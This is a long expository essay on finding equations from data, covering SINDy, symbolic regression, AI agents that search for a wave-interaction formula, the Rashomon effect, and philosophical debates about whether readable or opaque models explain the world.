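Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, proposed a faster method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It looks for differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change from the present values of all the variables. "Sparse" means the equations contain only a few terms. The user lists every candidate term in advance, so the program only has to decide which to keep.

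Their best-known test uses three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The researchers started a simulation at x = −8, y = 7 and z = 27, where the three rates of change are 150, −15 and −128, and ran it for 100,000 small steps. SINDy received the values of x, y and z and their rates of change, but not the equations.

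1. **The library.** For every step, it computed all the products of x, y and z up to the fifth order: 1, x, y, z, x², xy and so on up to z⁵. There are 56 of them.
2. **The regression.** For each of the three rates of change, least squares found the weighted sum of the 56 terms that matched it best. This gives 168 coefficients, and with noisy data practically none of them is exactly zero.
3. **The removal of small coefficients.** SINDy set every coefficient below a cutoff to zero and ran the regression again with the terms that remained. It repeated this until the list of terms stopped changing.

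The method kept only the seven terms that belong in the equations. Even with noise added to the rates of change, it recovered the first equation as −9.9996x + 9.9998y and the coefficient of 28 in the second as 27.998.

The recovered equations still can't forecast the system for long. The Lorenz system is chaotic, so a tiny error in a coefficient causes an error in the simulated path that grows exponentially. The path soon departs from the original, though it stays on the same butterfly-shaped attractor, the region the system keeps returning to. *Interface Fluctuations in a Turbulent Binary Fluid using Data-Driven Methods* (2026) reports the same outcome with a smaller library. Forecasting accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to the data-generating process, since Shmueli's false formula predicted better than the true one and the nearly perfect equations here predict an individual path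 badly.

The cutoff needs care because the size of a coefficient depends on the units. If someone recorded z in units a thousand times smaller, its values would be a thousand times larger, and the coefficient of xz in the second equation would shrink from −1 to −0.001. A cutoff of 0.01 would then delete an essential term. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling the variables first.

### When something is missing

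SINDy succeeded on the Lorenz system when its library contained every necessary term. Suppose the library had contained only a constant, x, y and z, without the products xy and xz. We can work out what least squares would return from a long run of data.

| Rate of change | True equation | Best fit without products |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10x + 10y | −10x + 10y |
| dy/dt | 28x − y − xz | about −13x + 10y |
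| dz/dt | xy − 2.67z | 0 |

The true first equation contains neither product, so the fit recovers it correctly. In the second, both coefficients have the wrong sign, because the x and y terms compensate for the missing xz term, which is large (z averages about 24). In the third, z is constant, because its rate of change is uncorrelated with all three variables over a long run. It is uncorrelated with z because z keeps returning to the same values, and with x and y because of the system's symmetry. Together, the three fitted equations are shorter than the true ones and just as easy to read, but a simulation of them oscillates regularly forever, without chaos.

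A missing variable causes a different problem. Suppose nobody measures z. When x and y are both 5, dy/dt is 35 if z is 20 and −40 if z is 35. No function of the current x and y can give both values for the same inputs, so a bigger library of such functions won't help. Researchers are better off if their measurements contain the right variables, even scrambled. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), Kathleen Champion and colleagues combined SINDy with a neural network that also learns the coordinates, and recovered the correct pattern of Lorenz terms from measurements that mixed x, y and z.

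A careful researcher would probably notice both of these omissions, because the equations would fit badly. Another of Brunton and colleagues' examples is more worrying, because there the wrong equation fits well. When a fluid flows slowly past a cylinder, it sheds whirlpools from each side in turn. The researchers summarised a simulation of this with three numbers, where x and y track the alternating pattern and z tracks a shift in the average flow. Fluid theorists had derived an equation of this form:

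dx/dt = μx − ωy + Axz

Once the flow has settled, z is always equal to x² + y². Data from the settled flow therefore fit this next equation equally well:

dx/dt = μx − ωy + Ax(x² + y²)

SINDy correctly found products of only two variables when the training data included flows that were still settling, but without those flows it returned the cubic form.

The two equations predict different effects from an intervention. Take μ = 0.1 and A = −0.1, and suppose that x² + y² and z are both 1, so that the oscillation keeps a constant size. If an engineer disturbs the average flow so that z drops to 0, the first equation predicts that the oscillation will start to grow at a rate of 0.1, while the second predicts that it will stay the same size.

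A bigger library can even make the correct equation harder to identify. If x shrinks as e^(−t) and y as e^(−2t), then y always equals x², so dy/dt = −2y and dy/dt = −2x² fit the data equally well. Only the first would be right if someone restarted the system with x = 1 and y = 5. Brunton and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a simple linear system, which SINDy identified correctly until they added fourth- and fifth-order terms to the library.

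They want equations like Newton's, which also cover disturbed bodies, unlike Kepler's laws, which describe only settled orbits. SINDy returns equations of the same form as Newton's. But the cylinder example shows that such an equation can still describe only the settled orbit if all the data come from that orbit.

### What the researchers built in

A 2009 paper in *Science* by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data*, made symbolic regression famous. Their program searched motion-tracking data from simple devices for quantities that stay constant as the device moves. One device was a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first. The program found its energy, which in suitable units has the form

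ω₁² + ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − cos θ₁ − cos θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two angles and ω₁ and ω₂ are the speeds at which they change. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had discovered such laws "without any prior knowledge about physics".

A search for constant quantities needs some way to reject useless ones, such as the number 7. Schmidt and Lipson scored each expression by how well it predicted how pairs of variables change together. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that this score built physics into the search.

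They begin by proving that the score can't work as printed. For an expression f and two variables x and y, the original paper defines

P = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

Q = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

and compares P/Q with the measured value of dx/dy. But P is always Q multiplied by dx/dy, whatever f is, so every expression gets a perfect score. When Hillar and Sommer computed the printed score for a harmonic oscillator, using Schmidt and Lipson's own data, it was the same for every candidate they tried.

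Since the program did find the right energy, they infer that it really used a different score. On their reconstruction, an expression does well if, for a position x and its speed v,

(dv/dt)(∂f/∂v) + v(∂f/∂x) = 0

This follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of classical mechanics. With a sign reversed, the condition amounts to Newton's second law for simple systems but not for the double pendulum. That would explain why the program failed to find the pendulum's Lagrangian, another function from which physicists derive equations of motion.

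*Science* rejected the comment, and Hillar and Sommer posted it online. Anyone who knows calculus can check their proof, but their account of the score the program actually used is a conjecture. Their charge is weaker for a single pendulum. With only one position, the condition above requires only that f stay constant over time, and looking for a constant takes no physics. With two positions, the condition is stricter than constancy because each position has to balance separately with its own speed.

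Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) stated their assumptions explicitly in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) to train a neural network to compute the force between each pair. The model calculated each body's acceleration by adding up the forces on it and dividing by an adjustable number specific to that body. PySR then searched for an expression that reproduced the network's forces at 500 sample points. It tried more than 100 million expressions, and the one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation.

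Much of Newton's physics was built into the model from the start. The model divided a force by an adjustable number to get an acceleration. This is his second law, F = ma, and it is why we can interpret these numbers as masses. The model also made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which is his third law. The researchers rotated the data at random during training so that no direction would be special, used a logarithmic scale for distances, and gave PySR the distance between the bodies as an input. They did not supply the inverse square, the product of the two masses or the masses themselves. They say that the method would not have worked without the built-in assumptions, and that any discovery requires some assumptions.

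The equation still did better than the network from which Lemos and colleagues had extracted it. It predicted the orbits more accurately, and when they substituted it for the network's force and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon. As in the derivation of Kepler's third law, a planet's own mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so that mass can be inferred only from the planet's pull on its neighbours.

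Lemos and colleagues add that the equation, unlike the network, can model a galaxy. Data from one solar system can't support this claim. When astronomers apply Newton's law to the visible matter in a galaxy, it gives the wrong speeds for the outer stars, and most conclude that the galaxy contains matter they can't see. They keep the law because of everything else they know about gravity. An unfamiliar equation that fit the solar system data equally well would not have that support.

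### Short equations and mechanisms

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers in this field confuse sparsity with interpretability. They classified 16 papers by what the authors seemed to mean by "interpretable". In all 16, the word meant, at least in part, that the equation was short and used familiar functions. It also meant that someone knew what the equation's terms stood for physically in only two of them.

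Their first example is a beam that is fixed to a wall at one end. Someone presses on the free end with force F, measures how far it moves, and fits the equation

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the beam's predicted movement is greatest when F is 10 and decreases as we press harder. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the stiffening of a beam that bends a long way, so she knows not to trust the equation beyond 10. Now let F be the hours a pupil studies and u the pupil's test score relative to the average. The equation is just as short, but we no longer know what the second term represents, or whether scores really fall after ten hours.

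In another example, a search returns an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c

A physicist can identify the first three terms on the right as the flow carrying the substance along, diffusion spreading it out, and a reaction producing more of it. The fourth term is just as short, but it corresponds to no known mechanism. Rowan and Doostan contrast this with a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched material. That formula contains nested logarithms and exponentials and 11 fitted constants, and hardly anyone could see from it how the material behaves. Rowan and Doostan still call it interpretable, because scientists know what stored energy is and how it fits into the mechanics of materials.

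One proposal is that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model that they can derive from those principles. By this definition, Kepler's laws were not interpretable in 1619 but became so about 70 years later, when Newton derived them.

The definition captures what was missing from Kepler's laws, but it is too broad when applied to the stored-energy formula. Rowan and Doostan would count the stored energy as interpretable even if a huge neural network computed it. A person could then know that the output is an energy without knowing how it depends on the inputs. For example, she might not know whether stretching the material twice as far would store three times as much energy or five.

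Gambhir and colleagues avoid this problem by using two words, "interpretable" and "explainable". They say Kepler's laws were interpretable from the start, because anyone could follow their structure, but nobody could yet explain them. Rowan and Doostan use "interpretability" for something close to Gambhir and colleagues' "explainability", so much of the disagreement is verbal. The two groups do differ about basic principles. Gambhir and colleagues hold that every genuine discovery must be both interpretable and explainable, and they treat Newtonian gravity as a model case. Rowan and Doostan say that nobody can interpret a basic principle, because there is nothing deeper to derive it from.

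Gambhir and colleagues also give an example that shows how hard an unfamiliar term is to judge. Suppose that symbolic regression on gravitational data returns the potential energy

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

Newton would have recognised the first term but not the second. He could have blamed the program for adding a needless term, trusted the whole result less, or concluded that his theory was incomplete. The equation passes de Regt's test of intelligibility, since a physicist can see at once that the extra term matters most close to the sun, but this doesn't help Newton choose among these responses. General relativity adds a term of this form for an orbiting planet, but in other data the same term could come from a faulty instrument.

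By Rowan and Doostan's definition, interpreting a term means connecting it to known principles, so nobody can interpret a truly unfamiliar term when it first appears. They therefore doubt that a search can discover something both new and interpretable where prior knowledge is lacking. That would leave automated discovery with what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which solves narrow problems within an accepted theory.

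This is correct, but scientists can learn a good deal about a term before they can derive it. The unknown term in the concentration equation is zero wherever the concentration is uniform. An experimenter could stir the fluid until the concentration is uniform and check whether the extra loss stops. If it does, she has some evidence about what the loss depends on, even though she can't say which mechanism is responsible. On Woodward's account, knowing what the loss depends on is part of explaining it.

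### Formulas that came before their explanations

Scientists have often used a formula for decades before anyone could explain it, which also supports a more hopeful view. Kepler used his laws to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi saw it happen, more than fifty years before Newton's *Principia* explained those laws.

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the visible wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

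wavelength = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4) nanometres

Setting m to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1, values that agree closely with the measurements. Setting it to 7 gives 397.0, and Balmer then learnt that astronomers had already observed that line. Johannes Rydberg soon generalised the formula, and in 1908 Friedrich Paschen found infrared lines that fit the general version, though nobody yet knew why the formula worked.

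Niels Bohr derived Balmer's formula in 1913 from a model of the atom in which the electron can have only certain energies. His derivation gave Balmer's constant in terms of the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. It also predicted, as Balmer's formula couldn't, that the wavelengths would be a quarter as long if the nucleus had twice the charge. This accounted for some puzzling lines that turned out to come from helium. Bohr later recalled that the matter became clear to him as soon as he saw Balmer's formula.

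Rowan and Doostan accept this use of short equations. They say that sparsity "leaves the door open for future interpretation", because a short equation is more likely than a neural network to be the result of a derivation. Kepler's laws helped Newton in this way by giving him definite results to derive, so that he could check his mechanics.

But we remember Kepler and Balmer because their formulas turned out to have explanations. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a rule for the distances of the planets from the sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance:

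distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The Titius-Bode rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units. With n = 0, 1 and 2, it gives 0.7 for Venus, 1.0 for the Earth and 1.6 for Mars. It also gives 19.6 for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781 at 19.2, and 2.8 for the asteroid Ceres, which Giuseppe Piazzi discovered in 1801 at 2.8. But it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 at 30.1. Most astronomers now regard the rule as at least partly a coincidence. In 1801, however, it was as short as Balmer's later formula for hydrogen's spectral lines and had also made successful predictions, so an astronomer could not have told from the equation whether it was a law or a fit.

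### Finding formulas that nobody has published

Famous laws are a poor test of language models because they appear in the training data. A model that returns Newton's law from orbital data may simply be recalling it. Two benchmarks from 2025, LLM-SRBench and NewtonBench, were designed to address this with problems that include familiar equations in unusual forms and altered versions of known laws.

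*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) solved this more directly, by using a formula that was not yet public. The formula describes how strongly waves on deep water interact. A program can already calculate this strength exactly for any permitted set of frequencies, but it returns only a number. The task was to find one formula that holds for any number n of waves and all frequencies when exactly two of the waves have negative wavenumbers (the sign of a wavenumber gives the wave's direction).

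The difficulty is that different polynomials apply in different regions. Let β be the smaller in size of the two negative waves' frequencies. Apart from a simple factor in front, the formula is a sum over every possible group of the other waves, including the empty group. Each group contributes

± max(0, β² − the sum of the group's squared frequencies)^(n−3)

with a plus sign if the group has an even number of waves and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If β² is 10, a group whose squared frequencies add up to 7 contributes 3^(n−3), and one whose squared frequencies add up to 12 contributes nothing. Where each of the other waves has a squared frequency above 10, only the empty group counts, and the sum is just 10^(n−3). This one-term formula is exactly right in its own region and wrong in others.

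The researchers gave the problem to six AI agents, including versions of Claude, Codex and DeepSeek. Each agent tried it three times, once with a useful hint, once with a misleading hint and once with no hint. The agent found a correct formula for at least one region in 15 of the 18 runs, but it found the whole formula in only four. In most of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had correct pieces but either failed to combine them or didn't test them across all the regions. Conventional symbolic regression and a version assisted by a language model also failed. With only one run per agent for each type of hint, these counts are too small to rank the agents or measure the effect of the hints.

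The formula's original discovery suggests that the agents lacked physical intuition and the persistence to look beyond a formula that worked in one region. A researcher working with Claude Code supplied both in March 2026. The researcher proposed the one-term formula and asked Claude Code to test it, then asked it to drop the assumptions about the frequencies and guess the general formula, and then to return to the case that had failed. After that, Claude Code found the full formula.

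Zhou and colleagues then organised agents into two teams, each with two "students" that tried different approaches and a lead agent that combined their results and looked for untested cases. Both teams found the complete formula without a hint, which none of the six single agents in the comparison had done. The teams also used more computing power, so the experiment doesn't show that the division of labour caused the improvement.

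These successes bear on Rowan and Doostan's doubt but don't refute it. The wave formula was new, and physicists can connect it to principles they already know because the numbers behind it come from the established equations of fluids. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar case from particle physics, in which GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for collisions of gluons and another model then proved it. Such a formula can be new and interpretable by Rowan and Doostan's definition only because the basic theory already existed. The formula is a short expression of what that theory implies, and an exact calculation could expose every wrong guess. A biologist or an economist who searches noisy data for an unknown law has neither an established theory to derive it from nor an exact calculation to check it against.

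The evidence for a formula can be incomplete even when the calculations are exact. The team of agents then studied a harder case, with three negative wavenumbers, and found a new formula for six waves. It passed 140 exact tests in 58 regions, but nobody has yet proved it.

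## What shows that a readable model describes the world?

Physicists can test a guessed wave formula against an exact calculation, but someone who fits a formula to medical records can test it only against the records. Two short formulas can fit those records almost equally well and still predict completely different effects from an intervention.

### Two formulas for one table

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points for every milligram a patient swallows, apart from some random variation:

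y = 2x₁ + noise

Here y is the fall in blood pressure, x₁ is the dose swallowed, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A nurse then writes the dose in the patient's chart as x₂, which equals x₁ plus a recording error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher receives a table of y, x₁ and x₂ for many patients, with no note of what the columns mean.

Two readable models of this table are y = 2x₁ and y = 2x₂. The first has a typical error of 1.000, all of it from the noise. The second also doubles the recording error, to 0.1, so its typical error is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Now suppose someone alters the charts to show 5 milligrams more while the patients keep taking the same tablets. This raises x₂ by 5 and leaves x₁ unchanged. The first model correctly predicts no change in blood pressure, but the second predicts a further fall of 10 points.

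Many other formulas do about as well. If the two coefficients add up to 2 and the one on x₂ is not too large, the error hardly changes.

| Formula | Typical error | Predicted further fall when x₂ rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 1.000 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.001 | 5 |
| 2x₂ | 1.005 | 10 |
| 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 1.005 | −10 |

The last two formulas fit equally well, but in one a higher chart entry lowers blood pressure, and in the other it raises it.

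Adding patients makes it easier to tell the two formulas apart, but slowly. In a sample of 100, the formula 2x₂ will by chance have a smaller error than the true formula about three times in ten. If the researcher fits both coefficients by least squares to those 100 patients, the coefficient on x₂ will typically miss its true value of 0 by about 2. She needs about 1,600 patients before the expected gap between the two formulas' squared errors is twice its standard error. Enough data can eventually show which formula is true because the chart sometimes differs slightly from the dose. If the nurse never made an error, the two columns would be identical, and no number of patients would distinguish the formulas.

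Even the true formula doesn't show what would happen if we changed x₂. Suppose that x₂ is instead the dose a doctor prescribes, and that patients follow their prescriptions almost exactly. The table could contain the same numbers, and y = 2x₁ would still be true. But raising x₂ by 5 would now lead patients to swallow about 5 milligrams more, and their blood pressure would fall by about 10 points. We expect this from a prescription but not from a chart entry because we know what prescriptions and charts are, and we couldn't have learned that from the formula.

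Because of this kind of ambiguity, McCormick counts neither predictive success nor a coherent explanation as sufficient evidence that someone has found the mechanism.

### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models are about equally accurate, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as the models whose training loss (their error on the data used to fit them) is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is a typical error of 1.005, all four formulas in the table belong to the set.

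Rudin uses this effect to argue for readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she reasons that finite data usually allow many nearly optimal models, and that a large collection of them probably includes a readable one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the collection must include one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the idea by treating each complicated model as a point in a space where models that make similar predictions are close together. The accurate models fill some region of this space.

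1. Assume that every complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
2. If the region is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre. That model lies inside the ball, and therefore inside the region, so it is accurate.
3. If four such balls fit inside the region without overlapping, there are at least four simple and accurate models.

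The argument depends mostly on its first step, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* calls the "closeness" assumption. This assumption is plausible for a table of medical measurements but much less so for photographs, where no short list of rules about pixels comes close to a good network. The argument also doesn't show how to find the simple model, which Rudin admits may be hard.

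Noise enlarges the Rashomon set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) points out that data about people are often noisy. Whether someone commits another crime within two years, for example, depends partly on later events such as finding a job. In the drug example, noise lets the wrong formula predict almost as well as the right one. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, the right formula, 2x₁, would have an error of 0.01, and the wrong one, 2x₂, would have an error of about 0.1. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise.

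The argument is a good reason to look for an accurate readable model, but no reason to believe the first one found. When one simple model is accurate, others often are too, and they can differ in form. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* discusses credit data that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released for a competition to explain opaque models. The organisers thought that no readable model could be accurate on these data. The paper shows that such models exist and presents simple models of completely different forms that perform similarly.

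Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. That is reasonable if they only want to predict who will repay a loan. If they want to know what repayment depends on, choosing by ease of reading could give them the equivalent of 2x₂. Noise makes readable models more competitive, but it also makes accuracy less helpful for deciding which of them is right. Both effects should be strongest in fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

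Researchers can use the Rashomon set as a check. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* suggests that the set may be large when many different algorithms perform equally well on the same data. A researcher who notices this can fit several good models and compare them. With the drug data, she would find that they disagree about x₂ and know not to trust any single coefficient. Agreement would be less informative than it sounds, because every good model would have relied on the charted dose if the table had contained nothing else.

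### Opacity or a missing link

If a formula as clear as y = 2x₂ can mislead its reader, clarity may matter less than people suppose. Sullivan similarly argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, limits how well we can understand the world with a neural network. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent.

Sullivan's first premise is that we can often use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how some parts of the model work. A climate model might compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A programmer can write this calculation in at least two ways, and nobody who studies the climate with the model needs to know which one the programmer chose. Similarly, we don't have to follow each coin on Schelling's checkerboard to see how mild preferences could produce segregation. Sullivan accepts that knowing only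 a model's inputs and outputs would not be enough for understanding. But she argues that neural networks are less opaque than that, because their makers know how they trained and tested them and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients, predicts 78 diseases. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not distinguish those who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly follows doctors' decisions to order tests, which are only a proxy for the disease.

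The second network detects melanoma from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so we have much more evidence that the network relies on something relevant. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which are cultural habits.

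Sullivan thinks we can gain the most understanding from the melanoma network and the least from the dating one. Since they are equally opaque, she attributes the difference to the evidence for the link. Without that evidence, a model can still provide a how-possibly explanation, which describes something that could produce the outcome. Schelling's model provided only this for segregation until researchers found limited evidence, many years later, that preferences affect where people move.

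The comparison supports the claim that a model's link to the world matters. It gives weaker support to the claim that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are opaque. To test the second claim, we would need two models with the same link to the world, one opaque and one readable. The pneumonia models come close to such a pair. Only the readable model's plots led the researchers to suspicious patterns beyond asthma, so opacity had made the weak links to the world harder to find.

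The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply to Sullivan that we need to understand a network better to explain anything with it. They reject the comparison with factorials. We can ignore how a program computes a factorial because we know exactly which function it should compute, but nobody can define the function that assigns the right digit to every picture of a handwritten number. There are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection has labels for 70,000. Saliency maps don't help much, since each describes how the network treats one picture and may not hold for a similar one.

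Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that to explain an outcome with a model, we need some reason to think the model predicts that outcome from the things the outcome depends on. But in general we don't know why neural networks do well on new cases. They cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of training images. Networks that normally learn to recognise images could memorise the shuffled labels too, so a network's success on its training data does not show whether it has found a real pattern. It might be relying on an accident of the data, in which case the basis for its prediction would not explain the outcome. Räz and Beisbart give the example of the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia research.

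Sullivan could answer that this is link uncertainty again, since the problem is how the model relates to the patients. Räz and Beisbart respond that we learn about the network itself when we find out which features it uses and how it combines them. They conclude that the two problems are not independent, because progress on one usually helps with the other.

This seems right, but the pneumonia example only partly supports Räz and Beisbart, because reading the curves did not reveal the role of intensive care. They also hope for theorems that limit a network's worst-case error, but such a theorem has to assume something about where the new cases come from. A limit that assumes patients receive the usual care would hold for a model that rates asthma patients as low risk, but it would not apply to asthma patients whom a hospital sent home because of the model.

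### Phenomenological models

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison between machine-learning models and toy models such as Schelling's. Schelling's rules for moving coins did not come from data about any city, whereas a network like Deep Patient learns from hundreds of thousands of records, which connect it to real patients from the start. Jensen therefore thinks it is better to see such networks as phenomenological models.

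Scientists call a model phenomenological if it describes how measured quantities vary together without describing what makes them do so. Balmer's formula for hydrogen was a phenomenological model before Bohr derived it. According to *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, phenomenological models use correlations in past data to predict statistically similar experiments, while mechanistic models represent causal relations among a system's components. That makes mechanistic models important for engineers who want to manipulate the components directly, though the boundary between the two types is hard to draw precisely.

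Jensen holds that a trained model usually captures a real dependency, but that we don't know which causal mechanism lies behind it. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and concludes that Sullivan credits machine-learning models with more explanatory power than they have. Her distinction fits y = 2x₂ well. The table already shows that the charted dose is connected with the fall in blood pressure, but the researcher doesn't know that both follow from the tablets. The example also shows that a phenomenological model can be perfectly readable.

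Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological ones. They find that people build machine-learning models mostly without regard to the theories of the relevant science, even if some theory gets in indirectly. Sullivan acknowledges in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that such models start from data, whereas traditional ones start from a theory or a hypothesis.

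Sullivan can fairly reply to Jensen that link uncertainty already covers this problem. She objected that Deep Patient followed doctors' decisions to order tests, which is a worry about what lies behind a real correlation, so the dispute is partly about words. Jensen's term is still more informative, because someone told that the link is uncertain might collect more records of the same kind, which would confirm the correlation without revealing the mechanism.

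A different reply is that Jensen's term requires too much. Suppose doctors assign doses of a drug at random and find that each additional milligram lowers blood pressure by 2 points. They now know something that blood pressure depends on, even if they have no idea how the drug works. By Woodward's standard, that is already part of an explanation.

Real data also connects a model only to the population that supplied the records, so a model that has learned a dependency there may fail in other populations.

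### A perfect record and a perfect explanation

Oh and Jin (2026) start from this kind of failure in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Scientists often train an opaque network, apply a post-hoc explanation to it, and present the result as a finding about the phenomenon. They usually check that the network is reliable, meaning its predictions match the outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the network computes. Neither check compares how the network works with how the phenomenon works, so Oh and Jin argue that a network and its explanation can pass both perfectly and still give us no certain knowledge of how the phenomenon works.

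The first of their three supporting cases concerns networks that detected Covid-19 partly from text printed on chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps were therefore faithful, since the networks did rely on the markers. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps had displayed the markers and the cloudy areas of lung in the same way, and only someone with knowledge of radiology could tell that the lung, but not the markers, could be a sign of disease.

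In the second case, testing at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose that sick and healthy patients lie in different positions for their X-rays at every hospital researchers can reach. One network detects the disease and another detects the position. Both predict perfectly for every available patient, so adding another such hospital can't distinguish them. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them, but no such patient turns up naturally. Researchers have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward where staff put everyone in the same position.

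The third case assumes a model that agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input. Two such models can reach the same outputs by different steps, just as one pupil may work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition while another remembers that it is 56. Suppose one model works as the phenomenon does and the other doesn't. A scientist who happens to have the first can read its explanation and form a true belief about the phenomenon, while a scientist with the second forms a false belief on equally good evidence. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist was lucky and does not have knowledge, much as Pritchard would say of someone who finds the correct equation by chance.

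A readable model has no separate explanation to check, so only its reliability remains to be tested. The formula y = 2x₂ passes that test, with an error only half a per cent above the smallest possible, but it still describes the chart incorrectly.

Oh and Jin accept that modellers can avoid the problem by restricting the model's form in advance so that it can contain only the right causes. But they point out that the restriction is then a claim about the world, and that the modeller needs evidence for it from elsewhere. Lemos and colleagues relied on such claims when they built Newton's second and third laws into their model of the planets. The makers of readable models usually restrict the form to suit the reader instead. For example, a rule that a formula may have only one input doesn't determine whether the right formula is 2x₁ or 2x₂.

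A causal restriction also constrains a model only at the level of detail it describes. It may force the model to take the right steps in the right order, but the model may still carry out each step in a way that has no counterpart in the phenomenon.

One objection to Oh and Jin is that we can learn about the world from explanations of a good model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that interpretation methods can reveal properties of the joint distribution of the data, meaning how often different combinations of values occur. Oh and Jin can accept this, because they use "structure" to mean a phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, and they set predictive regularities aside. Their conclusion therefore doesn't affect the health insurer in the pneumonia example, who needs only predictions.

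Reliability could also be good evidence without being conclusive. Testing at each new hospital can rule out some of the models that rely on accidental patterns, so a model that has passed many varied tests is more likely to be right than one that has passed only a few. Oh and Jin's second case shows only that some wrong models may remain. How much that matters depends on how many there are and how plausible they were to begin with, and judging this again takes some knowledge of the phenomenon.

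If "every possible input" includes every intervention, their third case counts against claims about mechanisms much more than against claims about what an outcome depends on. With a model that gave the right answer for every intervention, we could predict how blood pressure responds to the tablets, the chart and anything else we could change. On Woodward's account this would be a good explanation, although we would still not know the steps by which the drug acts. In practice nobody has such a model, and scientists face the first two cases instead.

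Oh and Jin do allow that explanations of opaque models can suggest hypotheses. They borrow from Räz and Beisbart the idea that we can understand a subject to some degree by grasping connections within it, even if we can't yet explain them. But they add that a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model before it is worth testing. For example, no doctor would propose that the letter on an X-ray causes pneumonia. They also report that Sullivan's later work rejects the assumption that machine-learning models must resemble their targets. A model can be useful without resembling anything, as long as scientists have a justified way of translating facts about it into claims about the world.

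### Evidence for the link

Unlike the user of an opaque network, a reader of the formula y = 2x₂ can see that the prediction depends only on x₂, so she knows what to change in an experiment. She still has to run the experiment to find out what happens in the world.

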